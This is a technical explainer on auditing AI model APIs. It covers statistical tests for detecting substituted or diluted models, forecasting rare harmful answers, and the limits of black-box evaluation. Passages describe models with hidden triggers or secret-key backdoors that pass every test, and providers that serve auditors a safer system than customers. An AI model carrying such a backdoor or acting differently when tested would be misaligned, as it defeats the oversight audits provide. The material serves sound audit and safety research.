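Zhu and colleagues summarise each test by its average chance of detection as f goes from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit quantised copies of three small models, the rank test averaged 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64. The test by Gao and colleagues, with the same 100 queries, averaged 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63. Hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. But for 8-bit copies of two of the models, the rank test averaged only 0.05, no better than accusing 5% of providers at random.

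### Single tokens close to a tie

A single token normally reveals less than a long answer, but a well-chosen prompt can make it reveal more. A model scores every possible next token, and at temperature T the odds between two tokens are e^(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their scores.

Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, and a small change to the model opens a gap of 0.01 between their logits. At temperature 1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting that reliably would take about 430,000 queries. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. Before the change, the chance of getting the same token six times in a row was only 3%, so six identical answers are good evidence that the model has changed. If the gap had already been 5, the model would almost always give the same token before and after the change, and more queries wouldn't help.

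Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, built a test called B3IT on this effect. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts whose most likely first tokens are tied or nearly tied. To find them, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that produce more than one first token. The output varies because rounding differs between runs, so this method would find no border inputs on an API without such differences. On most of the commercial APIs they tested, finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests. With 1,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one on 73% of 131 endpoints.

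The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. For each later check, the auditor sends each input three times, 15 queries in total, and compares the returned tokens with the recorded ones.

In tests on deliberately altered models, Chauvin and colleagues scored accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. B3IT scored 0.90 at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that used only the model's answers, a temperature-zero version of the test by Gao and colleagues, scored 0.88 at $67 a year. The reported 30-fold saving is in dollars rather than queries, and comes partly from using very short prompts with single-token answers.

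With so few queries, false alarms are possible. A prompt evenly balanced between two tokens gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. All five prompts do this about once in 1,000 checks, or about nine times a year with hourly checks. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days, and reported a change only if the answers were stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four. They found eight such changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these in its public changelog, which listed a switch from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one.

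B3IT compares an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, so it can't identify a provider that has served the cheaper model from the start. The auditor needs answers from the advertised model to detect that.

### Random strings and a budget fixed in advance

IRIS, which Zhang and colleagues released in July 2026, combines short answers with a reference model. The auditor asks for random strings, such as eight random digits or sixteen random 0s and 1s. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and each tends to repeat different patterns. For example, one model began 41% of its digit strings with 274 when set to its lowest reasoning effort.

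Before querying the suspect API, the auditor collects labelled strings from the reference model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier gives each new string a suspicion score, which is high if the string probably didn't come from the reference model. To check for a complete substitution, the auditor averages the scores of n strings and reports a substitution if the average exceeds a threshold set in advance.

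The auditor runs a pilot to determine n, the number of strings the audit needs. The rank error is the chance that n strings from the substitute model look less suspicious, on average, than n strings from the reference model. It falls roughly exponentially as n grows, so the auditor measures it for one to four strings, fits a straight line to its logarithm and extends the line to the target error. If the rank error is 20% with one string and halves with each extra string, it reaches 5% with three strings.

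A rank error of 5% doesn't limit false passes to 5%, however, because the auditor also has to set an alarm limit that rarely catches honest providers. Zhang and colleagues show that

probability of a false pass ≤ rank error/β.

Guaranteeing that both errors are at most 5% requires a rank error of at most 0.25%, which takes eight strings in this example. The inequality is loose, so fewer strings may be enough, but three are not guaranteed to be.

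When Zhang and colleagues tried this on six sizes of the Qwen3 model, 68% of the pilot's predictions were within a factor of two of the measured error. They also used the pilot to give more queries to the harder pairs of models. With an average of nine queries per pair, each asking for one digit, this brought the rank error down to 1% for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got nine. Eight-digit strings were much more informative. On 17 commercial and open models, eight strings were enough for an average rank error of about 1%.

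The table compares what the four tests require.

| Test | What the auditor compares the API with | Queries to the API | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of long answers | The advertised model's answers | 250 | 250 or more |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The advertised model's answers and weights | 100 | 10,000 |
| B3IT | The API's own earlier answers | 15 per check | 250, after a search for border inputs |
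| IRIS, complete substitution | Answers from the advertised model and likely substitutes | about 8 | about 100 per model for each kind of string |

These numbers aren't directly comparable because the tests had different targets. Detecting a quantised copy of the same model is much harder than detecting a different model.

### What it costs to detect dilution

A provider that diverts only some requests to another model is harder to catch, because most of the API's answers still come from the advertised model. The few suspicious answers have little effect on the average score, so IRIS has a separate mode for this case, called dilution. In this mode, the auditor counts telltales, which are answers whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold.

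Let q be the probability that an answer from the substitute is a telltale, and suppose for now that the advertised model never produces one. Each query then has a probability f·q of producing a telltale. The chance that n queries produce none is

(1 − f·q)ⁿ ≤ e^(−f·q·n).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/α)/(f·q).

If the provider diverts 10% of requests to a substitute model and half of the substitute's answers are telltales, f·q is 5% and the auditor needs 60 queries. This calculation applies the zero-failure rule, with telltales in place of prohibited answers and a threshold of 5%.

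The advertised model will sometimes produce a telltale too, with probability h per answer. An auditor who accuses the provider after a single telltale in n queries will wrongly accuse an honest provider with probability at most n·h. To keep this below 5% over 60 queries, h has to be below 0.05/60, or 1 in 1,200. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 3,600 reference answers without a single telltale. The auditor also has to choose the threshold using a separate set of answers, because a threshold set just above the highest score in a sample guarantees that the sample contains no telltales.

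Most of the work has therefore moved from querying the API to calibration, which takes 60 reference answers for every API query. This can still be worthwhile, because the auditor can generate reference answers on their own computers if the weights are public, and can reuse them for every provider that offers the same model.

If the advertised model often gives the same suspicious answers, the auditor can no longer rely on a single telltale. The telltale rate is h for an honest provider and

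h + f(q − h)

for one that diverts a fraction f of requests. The auditor has to distinguish these two rates, and the number of queries grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. When f is small and both error limits are 5%, this gives

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² h(1 − h)/[f²(q − h)²].

Halving f now requires four times as many queries instead of twice as many. The next table sets q at 50% and both errors at 5%. Its last column uses the fuller formula for comparing a failure rate with a pass mark, which also accounts for the two rates' different variances.

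| Diverted fraction | Queries, clean telltales | Clean reference answers needed | Queries, if 10% of honest answers are telltales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 | 900 | 58 |
| 20% | 30 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 10% | 60 | 3,600 | 710 |
| 5% | 120 | 7,200 | 2,640 |
| 1% | 600 | 36,000 | 62,000 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the substitute resembles the advertised model closely enough, no test of any kind can avoid the growth with 1/f². In this regime, n is proportional to 1/(f²χ²), where

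χ² = Σ (R(y) − P(y))²/P(y),

with the sum running over all possible answers y. An answer that the substitute often gives and the advertised model almost never gives has a very small P(y), which makes χ² enormous. The formula then no longer applies, and the auditor can use the cheaper test that looks for a single telltale.

The probability q that a response exposes the substitute depends on which model is substituted. Zhang and colleagues compared 4-bit copies of three Qwen3 models with the 16-bit originals, using 16-character strings of 0s and 1s. The value of q was 35% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 74% for the 1.7-billion and 100% for the 4-billion. If the auditor had calibrated the threshold well enough, catching a provider that serves the 4-bit copy on 10% of requests would take 86 queries for the smallest model and 30 for the largest.

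### How IRIS performs on diluted services

Zhang and colleagues simulated dilution by mixing real answers from the 17 models, which form 272 pairs of an advertised model and a substitute. For the median pair, they report that 64 queries were enough to detect a diverted fraction of 5%, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. The number of queries doubles each time the diverted fraction halves, which matches the formula for clean telltales.

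These counts come from a ranking diagnostic and give the number of queries at which a diluted set of answers looks more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time. In a real audit, the auditor has only one set of answers and must decide whether it is suspicious enough to accuse the provider. The test that Zhang and colleagues would use in practice had more modest results. It sends 80 queries and compares the telltale rate with the rate in fresh answers from the reference model.

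| Diverted fraction | Average chance of detection with 80 queries |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

The test wrongly flagged an honest provider 1.7% of the time on average. At 10% dilution, the diagnostic suggests that 32 queries are enough, but the test missed 70% of cases even with 80 queries.

The table also leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs, in which the substitute's telltale rate was too close to the advertised model's own. Some of these pairs are closely related models, such as two sizes of Qwen3. In others, the advertised model's strings aren't distinctive, so another model's strings rarely look out of place. Five advertised models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, account for 48 of the 54. Across all 272 pairs, the test reaches a 95% chance of detecting 30% dilution for only about half. An auditor can tell from the labelled strings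 whether a pair is too close before querying the suspect API.

The false-fail rate also varied widely between pairs. It was zero for more than half of them but 55.7% for the worst. High rates occurred mainly where the small sample of honest answers happened to contain no telltales, so even a few telltales from an honest provider looked like evidence of cheating. A more cautious version of the test, based on the exact binomial distribution, lowered the worst rate to 39% but also reduced the average chance of detecting 30% dilution to 78%.

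Another experiment shows how much an audit's accuracy depends on calibration. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many queries each pair should need to detect 30% dilution 90% of the time with at most 5% false fails. They had only about 33 calibration answers for each pair. The calculated number averaged 112 queries, but the audits detected the dilution only 73% of the time, and only 17.8% of the pairs the test could handle reached the 90% target. Even when calibrated on 1,000 reference answers, the single-telltale test with strings of 0s and 1s still wrongly failed honest providers 9 to 14% of the time.

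An auditor can also use the telltale rate to estimate f. If h is 10%, q is 50% and 22% of the API's answers are telltales, the estimate is

(0.22 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 30%.

If the substitute is unknown, q could be as high as 100%, and the same data show only that f is probably at least 13%, before allowing for sampling error. Zhang and colleagues report that their estimates are accurate to within about 4 percentage points, which is the average bias over many audits, and a single audit is less accurate. Even if the auditor could recognise every diverted answer, an estimate of a 30% fraction from 80 queries would have a standard error of 5 percentage points.

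These calculations assume that the provider decides separately for each request where to send it. A provider might instead divert requests in runs, for example by customer session or time of day. In a simulation with 30% dilution and runs of about 16 requests, the chance of detection with 80 queries fell from 100% to 77%, because the auditor saw only about five independent routing decisions. The 95% interval for f contained the true value only 35% of the time. The false-fail rate didn't change, since an honest provider diverts nothing. Spreading the queries over more sessions would help.

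IRIS normally fixes the number of queries in advance so the customer knows the price before the audit starts. Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions that can stop early, with a maximum of 200 queries: a betting test (an e-process) and Wald's sequential test. With 30% dilution, the betting test needed an average of 28 queries for one substitute and 68 for another, and detected both more than 99% of the time. With complete substitution, the averages fell to 8 and 17 queries. The betting test wrongly flagged an honest provider in 0.45% of audits, compared with 2.35% for Wald's test.

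This betting test saves queries only when the provider is dishonest, because it gathers evidence only for a fail. Auditing an honest provider almost always takes all 200 queries. An auditor who expects most providers to be honest would therefore save few queries and might do better with a fixed plan.

### Harmless differences

A rejection shows that the API's answers differ from the reference model's, but it doesn't explain why, and the answers can differ even when the provider is honest. Zhang and colleagues bought access to three open-weight models through OpenRouter, a service that resells many providers' models, and compared providers that offered the same model. They found significant differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers. Some providers openly used different levels of quantisation. Others advertised the same precision but gave clearly different strings, probably because they ran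 different kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic.

A trivial formatting difference can have the same effect. In an audit by Zhu and colleagues, the similarity test of Gao and colleagues rejected one provider's Mistral model every time. The provider's software left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%. The rank test had rejected this provider only 19% of the time even before that fix.

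Changing a model's settings can also cause IRIS to report a substitution. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the reasoning effort, IRIS reported a substitution in 61% of audits, compared with 78% for a different model. A small change in temperature led to such a report in only 8% of audits. They argue that customers can detect a change in reasoning effort from the number of tokens on the bill, but an auditor who sees only IRIS's report could easily mistake the change for a substitution.

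Larger samples detect smaller differences, so an auditor who sends enough queries could end up failing nearly every provider, even those that serve the right model. Suppose 10% of the reference model's strings are telltales, compared with 10.5% of the API's, because the provider uses different chips. An audit with 80 queries would almost never detect this difference, but one with 40,000 would reject the API 95% of the time, even though it serves the same model.

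A larger difference between two services' answers doesn't necessarily matter more. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between two services' answers with the difference in how many programming problems they solved. The distance explained only about 39% of the variation in that difference. In some cases the distance was large even though both services solved almost no problems, because their wrong answers differed.

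Before starting, the auditor needs to specify which differences are acceptable, for example by listing acceptable versions of the model. Gao and colleagues accepted both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of each Llama model, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both. This protects honest providers that use 16-bit numbers from being flagged, but makes other changes harder to detect. The auditor also has to collect reference answers from every version on the list.

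Another way is to set a limit on the difference and reverse the null hypothesis, so that the API passes only if its answers rule out a difference that large. The rule that looks for a single telltale already works like this. If 60 queries produce no telltale, the auditor can certify with 95% confidence that the provider diverts less than 10% of requests to any substitute that has at least a 50% chance of producing a telltale per query. This result doesn't cover substitutes that are harder to recognise or show that the API and the reference model are identical.

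The limit can also apply to the behaviour the customer cares about. Gao and colleagues point out that an auditor can compare answers by whether they pass an automatic check rather than by how similar their text is. The test then detects differences in task performance but not harmless differences in wording. It can also miss a substitute model that performs equally well. The customer may find that acceptable, but the provider would still be charging for a model it didn't serve.

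The auditor needs to know the assistant's rate of prohibited answers, and can measure it through the API without knowing which model is behind it. An identity test becomes useful when someone has already measured the reference model. Suppose the reference model's failure rate is 0.5%. If a substitute might fail on every prompt, the overall failure rate stays below 1% only if the provider diverts less than about 0.5% of requests to it. Ruling out a larger diversion takes about 1,200 queries and 72,000 clean reference answers, even if half of the substitute's answers are telltales. If the substitute fails on at most 5% of prompts, the provider could divert up to 11% of requests before reaching the 1% limit, and ruling out more takes only 54 queries and about 3,200 reference answers.

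An assistant with a 0.5% failure rate would need 1,941 queries to have an 80% chance of passing a direct test of that rate. If twenty providers offer the same assistant, it could take far fewer queries to measure the reference model's failure rate once and then use 54 queries per provider to check that each one serves that model. The auditor would have to know how badly the possible substitutes behave and make sure that every provider uses the same filters, instructions and settings as the reference model.

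## Failures too rare or too well hidden for the budget

An assistant certified at a failure rate below 1% may still give up to 10,000 prohibited answers per million uses. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes at least 2,995 queries and still allows up to 1,000. Lowering the limit to one per million would take about three million acceptable answers in a row. A customer might tolerate those numbers for rude answers, but not for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people.

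Random sampling can't estimate failure rates that low on an ordinary query budget. Researchers have tried to do better by measuring how close a model comes to failing on each prompt, but most of their methods need more access than an API normally gives. An auditor can also miss failures that are common in real use if they depend on something the test prompts rarely contain, or if the provider treats the auditor differently from its customers.

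### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A single acceptable answer doesn't show whether a prompt's elicitation probability, θ, is one in ten or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest values of θ in a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest values in a much larger one. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate θ for each of m prompts drawn from the distribution.
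2. Convert each θ into a score, −ln(−ln θ), which rises as θ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions these points will lie close to a straight line.
4. Fit the line, extend it to a share of 1/N, where N is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

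A straight line on this plot means that the logarithm of θ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a θ of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a θ of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has gone from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so it should go to 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and to about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have a θ of about 0.04%, although the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have produced no failures.

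The same line gives the share of prompts with a θ above some threshold, such as 50%. It also helps to forecast the chance of at least one failure when users send N prompts once each, which is

1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θ_N).

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to cause one. A million prompts that each have a one in a million chance of failing will produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

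### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. In most tests, the unwanted behaviour was producing one specific sentence that contained the harmful information. Someone with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a given sentence in a single step, without sampling any answers.

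Forecasts of the highest θ among 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the top ten.

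The forecasts that missed could be very wrong. The average error over the wider range was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Larger samples reduced the average error, to between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten with 1,000 test prompts.

The method did better at forecasting how many prompts would cross a high threshold when such prompts were too rare to expect in the test sample. Its forecasts were off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, while the log-normal curve was off by a factor of at least 2,000. The log-normal curve is only moderately too low in the upper tail, but a small error there greatly changes the forecast number of prompts above a fixed threshold.

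An auditor who sees only answers has to estimate θ by sending each prompt many times. With 100 answers per prompt, 900 prompts take 90,000 queries, as many as the auditor wants to forecast. Even then, if θ is 0.04%, 100 answers will usually include no failures. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. About three-quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether the highest θ would exceed 50%. They suggest saving queries by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

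### Rare answers to a single prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single answer per prompt can miss. They gave five open-weight models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreaks. They collected one answer to each request at temperature 0 and then 10,000 at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
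|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request that succeeds once in 10,000 tries the same as one that always succeeds, so it isn't a failure rate. Grading errors can also inflate it. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the grader was more reliable than that on Olmo's answers, but it could have made more mistakes on the other models' answers.

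Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes over three million queries per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this with importance sampling. An auditor of an API can oversample risky prompts because the auditor chooses the prompts, but here the aim is to oversample risky answers. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful answer by

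its probability under the original model / its probability under the altered model.

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.01% under the original model and 10% under the altered one. Each appearance has a weight of 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities. In 500 samples from the altered model, the answer should appear about 50 times, and the weighted average gives the correct 0.01%. With 500 samples from the original model, the auditor would miss it 95% of the time.

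The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works less well if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer that the original can give. In that case, most individual runs will give an estimate that is too low, although the average over many runs is still correct. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change a prompt's θ by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

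Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability θ of a harmful answer instead of estimating it. They treat the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token, and search it for partial answers that are already harmful. The probability of each partial answer is the product of its token probabilities. If the search finds three separate harmful partial answers with probabilities of 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.005%, θ is at least their sum, 0.035%, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

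This lower limit has no confidence level because it involves no sampling error. It depends on the grader judging each opening correctly, and on the rule that an answer with a harmful opening stays harmful however it continues. The search follows signs of harmfulness in the model's activations. If those signs are misleading, the search finds fewer harmful openings, which makes the limit lower but still valid.

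A lower limit on θ can justify refusing a certificate but not granting one, because the unexplored branches may contain more harmful answers. For an upper limit, Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which needs only sampled answers and so works over any API. Each of these limits applies to a single prompt, so an auditor would have to combine them over the whole prompt distribution to learn about the assistant's failure rate.

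### Why a forecast is not a certificate

The exact binomial bound holds for any pattern of failures, as long as the prompts are drawn independently from the stated distribution. A forecast also requires that the trend among the riskiest prompts in the sample continue among the much riskier prompts outside it.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a phrase that always makes the assistant fail, and θ is tiny for all the others. A sample of 900 prompts has a 91% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the forecast extends a line through ten ordinary prompts and shows no problem, although 90,000 uses will include about nine failures. The binomial bound after 900 acceptable answers is 0.33%, which is true but weak, because it allows for about 300 failures in 90,000 uses.

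Jones and colleagues give no margins of error for their forecasts and leave them to future work. They tested forecasts for samples up to 1,000 times as large as the original, always with prompts from the same distribution. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but this is hard to check.

| Method | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound | Answers only | Upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence |
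| Forecast by Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities, or many answers to each prompt | Forecast for a larger set of prompts, without a margin of error |
| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | Activations and token probabilities | Estimate for one prompt |
| Tree search by Nazeri and colleagues | Activations and token probabilities | Lower limit for one prompt |

Token probabilities are the easiest of these for a provider to supply, since it can return them with the answer and keep the weights private. But some APIs don't return them, and others return them only for the few most likely tokens. The forecast needs the probability of a specific sentence that the model is very unlikely to write, so a list of likely tokens isn't enough.

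### Failures that need a trigger

The phrase in the last example is a trigger, a feature of the prompt that switches on behaviour the model otherwise never shows. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint by a single author, works out what an auditor can learn about a model that may have one. Let u be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger and v the share of prompts in real use that contain it. The argument compares two models:

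1. The safe model never fails. The unsafe model gives exactly the same answers, except that it always fails when a prompt contains the trigger.
2. Each random test prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − u, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. This is at least 1 − n·u, and therefore close to 1 when n·u is small.
3. If all the prompts miss the trigger, the two models' answers have the same distribution. No analysis of the answers can then tell the auditor which model produced them.
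4. In real use, the safe model's failure rate is 0 and the unsafe model's is v. The auditor has to report the same estimate for both, and no number is close to both 0 and v.

Srivastava concludes that for at least one of the two models, the auditor's average error is at least

(v/4)(1 − u)ⁿ.

The steps above would support a limit twice as high. Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but in 20% of real prompts. With 299 queries, the auditor misses the trigger 97% of the time, and the average error is at least 4.9 percentage points for one of the models. To have a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, the auditor needs 29,956 queries, by the same formula as for zero failures.

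The gap between u and v makes this result serious. If the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, v equals u and the unsafe model fails on only 0.01% of real prompts. That meets the customer's 1% requirement, so certifying the model is correct. Srivastava's argument therefore doesn't contradict the binomial bound. The danger is that people will apply the certificate to prompts from a different distribution than the one tested.

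In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers test a self-driving car mostly in good weather and sell it to someone in a snowy region. They chose poor test conditions, and anyone who thinks to test in snow can correct this. An auditor of the assistant can make the same kind of correction by drawing prompts from the customer's own logs, or by testing rare but important groups of prompts separately.

### Whether adaptive querying can find the trigger

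Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, using each answer to choose the next prompt can't help an auditor find the trigger sooner. In such a case, the trigger is a set of prompts scattered at random among all possible ones, rather than a word or a topic. Earlier acceptable answers then give no hint about where the triggering prompts lie, so each new prompt has a probability u of being in the set, however the auditor picks it. After n queries, the chance of having found a triggering prompt is at most n·u.

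The average error in this case is at least (u/4)(1 − n·u), which depends on u rather than v. With 299 queries and a trigger on one prompt in 10,000, this lower bound is about 0.002 percentage points. Srivastava explains that a randomly scattered set is, on average, as rare in real use as in testing. In this construction, a trigger can be rare in tests and common in use only if whoever supplies the real prompts has privileged information about it.

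Another theorem shows that, under standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography, a model could behave safely in every practical test and still fail on every prompt from someone who holds a secret key. The auditor can't guess the key, so a larger query budget doesn't help. Querying alone therefore can't rule out every hidden behaviour, but the theorem gives no reason to think that any particular assistant has one.

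All of these results assume that an auditor can distinguish the unsafe model from a safe one only on trigger prompts. A real model that fails on a rare phrase may also behave slightly oddly on similar phrases, and an adaptive auditor can use those responses to choose its next queries. Srivastava says that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers, and leaves open whether adaptive querying beats random sampling for more realistic models.

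### When the provider treats the auditor differently

A provider benefits from passing an audit and may be able to tell which queries come from the auditor. Suppose its assistant gives prohibited answers to 5% of customers' prompts, but the provider answers the auditor with a safer system that fails on 0.1%. Increasing the audit from 299 queries to three million would estimate the 0.1% rate more precisely, but would not reveal the 5% rate that customers experience. The certificate's statistical guarantee covers only the system that answered the auditor.

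*On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) studies a regulator that audits an online platform using both an API the platform provides for audits and data the regulator collects from the public website as an ordinary user. The platform might manipulate the API's answers, and disagreement between the two sources suggests that it has.

They prove that if the regulator can check every API answer against the website, it can also carry out the whole audit from the website, and the API is only a convenience. So if the audit needs the API, the regulator can't check at least some of the API's answers and has to trust them.

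Imperfect checks can still be useful. In a simulation, a video platform paid some creators at a higher rate than others and falsified about one API answer in 15 to hide it. The regulator had about 200 queries. It used 46% of them only to measure the pay gap and the rest to check API answers against the website, and it found at least one inconsistency 96% of the time. By the zero-failure arithmetic, 47 checks give a 96% chance of catching a platform that falsifies one answer in 15, but the same chance of catching one that falsifies one in 100 requires about 320.

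The margin of error in that simulation was 10%. The platform broke the rule because the more popular of two creators earned more only 77.6% of the time, but the rule required more than 80%. If the margin is in percentage points, the regulator would usually have caught the platform's false answers but couldn't have shown that it broke the pay rule.

For the assistant, the second source is an ordinary customer account. The assistant's answers to the same prompt vary anyway, so the auditor has to compare failure rates between the two channels instead of individual answers. If the assistant fails on 0.5% of the auditor's prompts and 5% of customers', this takes roughly 200 queries through each channel. But an auditor who can send 200 queries as an ordinary customer can probably send 299, which is enough to run the whole audit without the special channel.

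This works only if the provider can't recognise the auditor's customer accounts. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues make the same assumption about the website, and say that a reliable audit is impossible without this assumption or another in its place. They also warn that data collected this way might not count as legal evidence.

### Why cleverly chosen queries don't prevent manipulation

Yan and Zhang's method limits what a provider can gain by answering honestly during the audit and changing its model afterward. The new model has to repeat the recorded answers, because the auditor could send the same queries again.

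Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show that this protection disappears for very flexible models. Suppose the provider's model makes yes-or-no decisions and can produce any pattern of them. The answer to one query then puts no limit on the answer to any other. The gap between two groups' approval rates can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, a range of 2. After the audit, the width of the range still open to the provider is

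2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

This formula depends only on the number of queries in each group, so no strategy for choosing them does better than random sampling. If the auditor queries 10% of each group, the remaining range is 1.8, almost as wide as before. To determine the gap to within ±0.02, the auditor must query 98% of all possible inputs.

The experiments covered four types of model on three datasets, with 500 settings and audits of 10% of the data. A model's capacity was measured by how well it could fit randomly assigned labels. The higher the capacity, the further a provider could move the gap after the audit. Flexible decision-tree models came close to the maximum range on two of the datasets, but the effect was much smaller on the third, which records criminal defendants. Linear models left very little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets.

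Godinot and colleagues argue that the result also holds for large models that fit most but not all patterns. Their proof of this is less convincing, because the limit it gives is zero or negative when the auditor queries the same share of both groups. Their experiments also cover only small models that make decisions from tables of data. Still, a modern language model is far more flexible than these, so an auditor shouldn't expect a clever choice of prompts to stop the provider from changing the assistant later. The auditor would have to send fresh prompts after the change.

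### What deeper access would add

Each problem above supports part of Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors access to the model's weights and the developer's documents. With token probabilities and activations, an auditor can estimate values of θ too small to measure without thousands of queries. Training data and internal test reports may show where to look for a trigger. An auditor who has a copy of the weights can also run tests without revealing the prompts to the provider.

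An auditor with a copy of the weights still has to check that customers receive the same model through the API, using the identity tests that detect substitution and dilution, and that the provider applies the same filters and instructions. If the provider can recognise these checks, it could answer them differently, as it could with any other query, so the auditor should send them from ordinary accounts too.

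Access to the weights does not guarantee that an auditor will find a hidden trigger either. Srivastava gives a sample size for auditors who use a probe, a detector that reads the trigger from the model's internal state, but the proof contains a mistake. The formula meant to correct for the probe's errors can introduce new ones. If trigger prompts and ordinary prompts are equally harmful, and the probe correctly classifies 80% of trigger prompts and 90% of ordinary prompts, the formula overstates the harm from trigger prompts by 14%.

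Providers have reasons to refuse deeper access, since weights can leak and training methods are trade secrets. Casper and colleagues respond that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce those risks. For example, an auditor might work on the provider's premises or use an interface that allows experiments on the model but prevents copying.

An auditor limited to queries can still show that an assistant is unsafe. If the auditor gets working instructions for fraud, the assistant can produce them, whatever it does on other prompts. A provider that gives the auditor safer answers than its customers get can hide failures, but it has no reason to invent them. A fail on 12 prohibited answers in 628 queries therefore still stands, and the provider's customers probably see an even higher failure rate. A pass depends on more assumptions, because it gives an upper limit on the failure rate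 only for prompts from the stated distribution, and customers can rely on that limit only if they get the same assistant the auditor did.

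## Rate limits, prices and changes during the audit

At late-2026 prices, the 29,956 clean answers needed to certify a failure rate below 0.01% cost about $960 from a strong commercial model. Collecting them can take from an hour to a month, depending on the provider's rate limits. Those limits can also distort the result, because the calls that get no answer may not be a random sample and a slow audit gives the provider more time to change the assistant.

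### Time and money

A provider may limit requests per minute, tokens per minute and requests per day. The tightest limit sets the duration, so with all three terms in the same unit of time,

duration = the largest of: n/(requests per minute), n × (tokens per query)/(tokens per minute), n/(requests per day).

The cost is

n × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + cost of grading one answer).

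At 60 requests a minute, 29,956 queries take about 8.3 hours. With a cap of 1,000 a day, they take 30 days. If each query uses 500 input tokens at $4 per million and 1,500 output tokens at $20 per million, it costs 3.2 cents, and the whole audit costs about $960 before grading. The assistant's 299-query certificate costs less than $10 and takes five minutes at 60 requests a minute.

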